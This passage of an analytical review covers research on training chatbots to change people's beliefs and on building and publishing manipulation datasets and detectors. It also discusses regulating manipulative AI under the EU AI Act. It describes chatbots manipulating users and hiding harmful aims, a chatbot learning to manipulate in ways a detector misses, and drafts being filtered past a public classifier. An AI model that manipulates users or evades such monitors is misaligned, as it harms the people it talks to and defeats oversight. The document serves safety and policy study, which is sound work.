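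This made the two Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The smaller model's effect on people rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". That is a loose description, because fine-tuning the small model made no detectable difference. It matched the larger systems only when a second model, a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, chose its replies. A laptop can run the small model, but collecting the conversations is much harder.

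The reward model helped commercial chatbots less, with an average gain of 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these chatbots produce more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also think a reward model could do better than theirs, which compared only replies written under the same instruction.

An ordinary update can change a model's persuasiveness by more than either figure. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original persuasive effect remained.

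Accuracy seems to fall because the models make more claims. With the reward model, the Llama chatbots made about one more checkable claim per conversation, and across the experiments each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions.

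Lying didn't seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. One group talked to a Llama model explicitly told to use fabricated information, which made more false claims but changed minds no more effectively. The errors therefore look like a side effect of producing many claims quickly. If so, a developer with honest aims could check the facts without losing much persuasive power. But fact-checking would not reveal a hidden aim or which true facts the chatbot had left out.

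### Why belief change is the more dangerous target

Tactic labels limit what training can reward, because annotators can only mark tactics that are in their taxonomy and visible in the text. A chatbot trained to raise a tactic score will therefore tend to produce manipulation that people recognize. A persuasiveness score rewards anything that persuades people, such as a good argument, a misleading statistic or a remark that plays on someone's loneliness, so it can also reward methods that no one has named.

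Optimizing a chatbot for persuasion produces text that is harder to detect as manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive chatbots mostly made many factual claims, which a detector looking for guilt trips or threats would usually miss. A monitor would need to check the claims and have information about the chatbot's goal.

Much of what a persuasiveness score rewards isn't manipulation. A chatbot that learns to give people more relevant facts may leave them better informed. Whether the result is manipulative depends on whose aim it serves and whether the chatbot hides that aim, and the score measures neither. A developer who wants only honest persuasion has to add something else to the reward.

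Goodhart's law applies to these scores too, since a reward model can be wrong about what persuades people. The modest gains for commercial chatbots suggest that current scores are rough. But the reward model's errors shrink as the manipulator collects more data, whereas errors in a tactic score make deliberate misuse less effective from the start.

### Training against simulated listeners

Because recruiting thousands of people is expensive, some researchers train persuaders against language models that play the listener. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade a larger Llama model. The smaller model also became better at persuading models from other developers, but it remained much less persuasive than the strongest models of the time.

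Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, got larger gains by measuring the listener's attitude throughout the conversation. The listener is a language model with a hidden psychological profile, such as a dislike of being pressured or a belief tied to its sense of identity. After each exchange, a temporary copy of the listener answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is effective, and whether the listener is now more open to the proposal. The reward includes the change in these answers since the previous turn and whether the listener finally agrees.

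A model with only 4 billion parameters trained this way won full agreement in 52.5 percent of 120 new scenarios on topics such as health, money and work, compared with 25.8 percent for the best untrained model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The same small model reached 35.8 percent when trained only on the outcome and a judge's rating of its strategy. The small model also won full agreement from listeners it had not trained against, in 75 percent of scenarios with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison did not include the largest models available.

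Most of the gain came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision. The trained model opened about 80 percent of conversations by asking about the listener's concerns, then moved on to concrete plans and requests for commitment. Both a good counselor and a con artist might do the same, and a classifier trained on *MentalManip* would probably flag little in either case.

When belief change counted for twice as much in the reward, the listener became just as receptive but fully agreed in only 30 percent of scenarios. The model had learned to make the listener more favorable without getting a decision, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

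Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more persuasive chatbots could spread misinformation or help adults groom children online, and they leave ethical constraints to future work. They suggest asking the listener whether it feels pressured and lowering the reward when it does, which would penalize only pressure that the listener notices. None of their experiments included that question.

All the listeners were simulated, so it is unclear how well these skills would work on people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they would. On its test of how closely changes in a simulated listener's beliefs match changes in people's, ordinary language models scored 64, compared with 80 for a human reference. A simulator that explicitly estimates its own beliefs and updates the estimate after each message scored 81. The framework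 also records people's beliefs from turn to turn, so simulators can be compared with them. Better simulators would make persuasion studies cheaper and spare participants from being manipulated, but they would also be more useful for training a manipulative system.

### What follows for datasets that record belief shift

Like the data behind Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model, PUPPET pairs each transcript with ratings taken before and after the conversation. It has 1,035 conversations, about one fifty-fourth as many. Without training on PUPPET, GPT-4o could predict its belief shifts only roughly, and training on a thousand examples may not improve those predictions much. Contro and colleagues' argument from size is therefore more convincing for PUPPET than for *ChatbotManip*, but it gets weaker if researchers publish more such datasets and someone pools them.

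Unlike the political experiments, PUPPET contains conversations about money, health, work and loneliness, and in some of them the chatbot had a hidden harmful aim. Someone who wanted to exploit people seeking advice would find these more relevant than debates about government policy. PUPPET's personality profiles may matter less, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added only 0.4 points on average, even when the reward model used people's demographic details and political views.

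Protective and harmful uses are more closely linked for models that predict belief change than for tactic labels. Shen and colleagues want auditors to measure a chatbot's effect on beliefs instead of only detecting tactics. This requires a model that predicts how far a conversation will move someone, and Hackenburg and colleagues used a model of that kind to choose more persuasive replies. Any improvement in its accuracy helps both uses. In PUPPET, GPT-4o's predictions were best for personalized conversations with a harmful aim, which matter most to both auditors and manipulators.

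How much a public dataset helps depends on who is using it. A company with a popular chatbot can already see whether users buy what it recommends or come back the next day, so it has a larger and more relevant record of people's reactions than PUPPET provides. A small-time scammer can tell an existing model what to aim for and, judging by Sabour and colleagues' results, may get most of the effect that way. Published records of belief shift would most help a group such as a political influence operation that can train a scoring model but has no large audience of its own to learn from.

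## Should such datasets and classifiers be published, and how should they be used?

Publishing tactic definitions, labeled conversations and the classifiers trained on them probably helps defenders more than manipulators. Records of how much particular conversations changed people's minds need more care, because a manipulator can't get that information by asking a language model. A developer who trains a model on a classifier's score needs another way to check the result.

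### Differential technology development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that bans on profitable technologies seldom hold everywhere, but that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He concluded that they should try to slow down the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into advice for governments, funders and companies, citing the priority given to low-emission technologies to limit climate change.

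Sandbrink and colleagues describe four categories of technology, and tools related to manipulation can fall into any of them:

- Risk-increasing technologies cause harm or could cause a catastrophe. A chatbot trained to change people's beliefs as much as possible would be one.
- Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful. A manipulation classifier does this when developers use it to filter a chatbot's training data.
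- Defensive technologies reduce the risk without modifying the risky technology. A classifier on a user's phone that warns about someone else's chatbot is an example.
- Substitute technologies offer similar benefits with less risk, as a shopping assistant might if it told customers which products it was paid to promote.

One classifier can belong to several of these categories, depending on who uses it. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes the same problem with missile shields, which look defensive but may make a country readier to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. He finds that well-informed people can disagree about whether a technology is "obviously" defensive or offensive, and concludes that independent evaluators need to reassess such judgements regularly.

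The approach works only if someone can predict a technology's effects and can influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, even when a harmful technology has already spread widely. They describe the approach as one way to generate policy options, which then need broader scrutiny. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes the same argument under a new name.

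Widely available models already manipulate people when told to. Withholding a list of tactics would not change that, but better detectors could still reduce the harm.

### Who gains from a release?

A manipulator gains little from tactic labels. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, giving a chatbot a list of psychological strategies barely changed how many people it steered toward harmful choices. Defenders gain more, because a charity or consumer agency may not be able to pay people to label thousands of conversations, and without labels it can't train a detector or test one that it buys. The tactic definitions can also help the people being targeted, as they did in the interface that Smith and colleagues built.

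The small size of *ChatbotManip*, which Contro and colleagues count as a safeguard, gives limited protection because their paper includes the prompt template that produced the conversations, and anyone could use it to generate thousands more. The stronger argument for publishing is that a model able to follow the template can already write manipulative text.

Researchers can test this argument before they publish a new taxonomy by repeating Sabour and colleagues' comparison with the taxonomy in place of the list of strategies. If the taxonomy makes no difference, withholding it would protect nobody. If it does make a difference, that would be a reason to delay the release or leave out some details.

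Publishing a classifier also lets manipulators run drafts through it and send only the ones it misses. Withholding the classifier but publishing its training data would not prevent this, because others could train a similar one. A monitor that faces determined opponents therefore needs some private training data or a private classifier.

Records of belief change help both sides more directly, because the auditors Shen and colleagues have in mind need them, and so does anyone training a chatbot to persuade. Bostrom considered advances that help attack and defense equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible party makes them first. That exception is an argument for giving auditors early access.

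One compromise would be to publish the conversations with the average belief change for each experimental condition, and to share individual ratings only with researchers who apply for them. Someone would have to judge the applications, and a small consumer group might struggle to win approval that a well-known university would get easily. Open release seems reasonable for PUPPET, which has about a thousand conversations. The case for restrictions would be much stronger for a collection of 50,000 conversations about debt or loneliness, especially if it recorded what each person did afterwards.

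### What researchers have released

Four of the main projects have published their materials.

| Project | Public material | Main safeguard or argument in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| MentalManip | Dialogues, labels, code and the list of 175 phrases | A warning about scam chatbots |
| ChatbotManip | Labeled conversations, tactic definitions and the prompt template | The dataset's small size |
| PUPPET | The dataset, plus the prompts for the chatbots and for predicting belief change | Ethics review, with no extreme or illegal topics |
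| Google DeepMind study | Testing protocols, study materials and the experimental platform | Review by a board that independent academics chair |

The ethics sections for *MentalManip*, *ChatbotManip* and PUPPET set no conditions on who may use the data or for what purpose. Most of the safeguards protect the people who took part. Wang and colleagues rewrote some of the profanity in their film dialogues to spare the annotators. Shen and colleagues told participants about the hidden aims afterwards, and Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure they understood.

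Shen and colleagues write that only the research team could access their stored data, but the paper links to a public dataset. Their ethics statement does not explain which details the public version leaves out. This matters because participants answered questions about their personality and values, and some talked about loneliness or their relationships.

A license can limit how a published dataset is used. A third-party copy of the *MentalManip* GitHub page lists CC BY-NC 4.0, which requires credit and forbids commercial use. If the original has the same terms, a scammer would ignore them, while a company that wanted to use the dialogues to make its chatbot less manipulative might decide that the license forbids it.

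A license could instead allow commercial detection and safety work but forbid training a system to manipulate people. It would still not deter criminals, and a court might struggle to decide whether a company had violated it by training a sales chatbot. But it would give researchers grounds to act against a legitimate company that misused their data.

Google DeepMind's release shows another way to favor defense. Akbulut and colleagues published their testing protocol, so other developers can repeat the study with their own chatbots. The protocol doesn't include a record of which replies changed people's minds, so someone using it to improve a manipulative chatbot would have to recruit participants first.

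### Train on a detector or keep it as a check?

Training a chatbot on a detector can help everyone who uses it, while warnings help only people who have a monitor and pay attention to it. User ratings may already be rewarding manipulation, so leaving the detector out of training isn't neutral. If a developer knows that its chatbot makes lonely users feel guilty about leaving, it is hard to justify keeping that behavior so that the detector stays reliable. Cundy and Gleave's experiments also showed that training on a lie detector can make a model more honest when the detector misses very few lies.

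The argument for keeping the detector out of training is that its score stays informative. After training, a low score could mean that the chatbot manipulates less or that it has learned to manipulate in ways the detector misses, as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot did. A developer whose detector is no longer informative needs new labels and a new model to replace it. Other methods, such as collecting users' ratings later or training on explanations of why manipulation is wrong, reduce the pressure to manipulate without making the detector less informative.

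Current detectors flag many harmless conversations, so keeping them as checks rather than optimization targets seems the better default. That could change if a detector made very few mistakes on conversations like those used in training.

Developers can also train on one detector and test with another, but this works well only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose that a chatbot has 1,000 manipulative conversations, and that each detector catches 80 percent of such conversations in ordinary tests. Suppose also, for simplicity, that training removes everything the first detector catches and changes nothing else. The 200 manipulative conversations that remain are all ones the first detector misses, and the second will miss them too if it makes the same mistakes.

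An auditor who trusts the 80 percent figure would estimate how many conversations remain by dividing the number the second detector catches by 0.8.

| How the second detector does on those 200 | Conversations caught | Auditor's estimate | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 20 percent, as in ordinary tests | 160 | 200 | 200 |
| Misses 50 percent | 100 | 125 | 200 |
| Misses 90 percent | 20 | 25 | 200 |

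In the last row, the second detector's results appear to confirm that training almost eliminated manipulation, although a fifth of the original manipulation remains. The example leaves out false alarms, which would make the estimate even less reliable. It also leaves out any new manipulation the chatbot learns because the first detector misses it.

The existing datasets are likely to share mistakes, since ReaMent and MultiManip both borrowed from *MentalManip*. A detector trained on one of these and tested with another may pass for reasons that have little to do with the chatbot. Using the same language model for both judges causes a similar problem. Shen and colleagues ran the prompts from several earlier projects on GPT-4o, so GPT-4o could have missed the same cue with every prompt.

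Developers can measure some of this overlap before training by collecting labeled manipulative conversations that the training detector misses and checking what share of them the second detector catches. That share is a better guide to how the second detector will perform after training than its recall on the whole test set. It doesn't account for manipulation that the annotators also missed.

A check that doesn't rely on reading the text for tactics is less likely to share those blind spots. After training, a developer could repeat Akbulut and colleagues' comparison between a chatbot and cards or, for a companion app, measure how long users stay after saying goodbye. These checks have weaknesses too, since a helpful chatbot also changes people's choices, but they can detect influence that uses none of the labeled tactics.

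Any check becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to decide which version to release. They should look at the results rarely and avoid training on the flagged conversations. An outside auditor could hold the test conversations, which would also keep them from accidentally entering the training data. Public datasets are poorly suited to this kind of testing because language models learn from large amounts of web text, which may include them. A sensible compromise is to publish most of the data and the collection method, and to keep a smaller set private for the final test.

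### Rules that create demand for detectors

Companies have legal reasons to look for manipulation, especially in the European Union. Article 5 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. One part of the ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and another covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

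The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on Article 5 are not legally binding. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's ability to decide for themselves. Susser and colleagues draw a similar distinction, but annotators have found it hard to apply to transcripts.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, which includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. A company that signs the code therefore has a reason to measure manipulation even if none of its products comes close to breaking Article 5.

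In September 2025, Google DeepMind also added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for. A model would reach the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, in a way likely to cause severe harm on a large scale. The study by Akbulut and colleagues extends the tests the company reported under this framework for Gemini 3 Pro.

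A tactic classifier can't show whether a model has reached that threshold, because the threshold concerns how much the model can change people. Akbulut and colleagues' results didn't support a reliable link between manipulative cues and influence. The researchers explain that with such a link, a developer could estimate a model's effect on people by testing its replies before release.

### Could a classifier's verdict meet the legal test?

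A classifier's output could help start an investigation under Article 5, but it could not prove a violation. Most of what a regulator has to establish in a case about manipulative techniques depends on facts outside the conversation.

| What the regulator has to show | Useful evidence | What a tactic classifier adds |
|---|---|---|
| The system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | The chatbot's instructions, training records and conversations | Conversations worth reading |
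| The technique aimed to distort behavior materially, or did so, by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Company documents, or a comparison with people who used a chatbot without the technique | Weak evidence at most |
| It led people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made | The same comparison, measuring what people chose | Very little |
| The decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to | Financial losses, medical records or expert evidence | Very little |

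Shen and colleagues describe existing detectors as "linguistic classifiers", not "behavioral predictors". Article 5 mostly concerns behavior, so a lawyer could not use a high score from one of these detectors to argue that a chatbot had changed someone's decision.

Experiments on people can provide better evidence, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm in order to measure it. Participants in their study therefore risked only a small bonus. A regulator would have to argue that an effect on small sums in a study makes serious losses likely in real life. The words "reasonably likely" make this easier, because the regulator doesn't have to wait for a serious loss to occur.

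The legal categories also differ from the labels in the datasets. The five vulnerabilities in *MentalManip* include naivety and low self-esteem, while Article 5's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only age, disability, and social or economic situation. A "low self-esteem" label would therefore not establish the kind of vulnerability the law requires. Jiang and colleagues come closer with classifiers trained to spot replies that exploit a customer's money worries. Contro and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out which taxonomies would be useful in litigation.

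Some of the most serious harm may come from conversations that a classifier would not flag. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) cites a chatbot that gave weight-loss advice to a person with an eating disorder. Such advice could be dangerous without containing a guilt trip, a threat or a lie, and whether it counts as manipulation depends on what the chatbot was trying to do. The advice is harmful because of who received it, and a classifier that is given only a single reply might not have that information.

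Krook also argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots, in which months of seemingly insignificant conversations worsen a person's mental health. The Act covers significant harm that builds up over time, but this harm is hard to prove because most detectors score one conversation or one reply. A regulator would need a user's whole history and some way to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in that person's life. Krook therefore also considers other laws, including those on consumer protection, data protection and medical devices.

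The classifier is most useful for finding patterns. Suppose a regulator asks a companion app company for 10,000 replies to users who have said goodbye, and the classifier flags 3,000 of them. Investigators could read a random sample of the flagged and unflagged replies to estimate how many were manipulative, then demand the chatbot's instructions and training records. Instructions to keep users talking by making them feel guilty would be better evidence of the chatbot's objective than any classifier score. If no such instructions existed, the regulator would have to rely more on the replies' effects on users, since the chatbot could have learned the tactic from user ratings.

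A low score should carry even less weight as evidence that a company has complied. If regulators accepted a low score from one detector as proof, companies would have a strong incentive to train against that detector, and some would probably end up with chatbots that manipulate in ways it misses. Regulators can ask companies to explain how they test for manipulation without promising to accept any one score, and they can run their own tests with conversations the companies have never seen.
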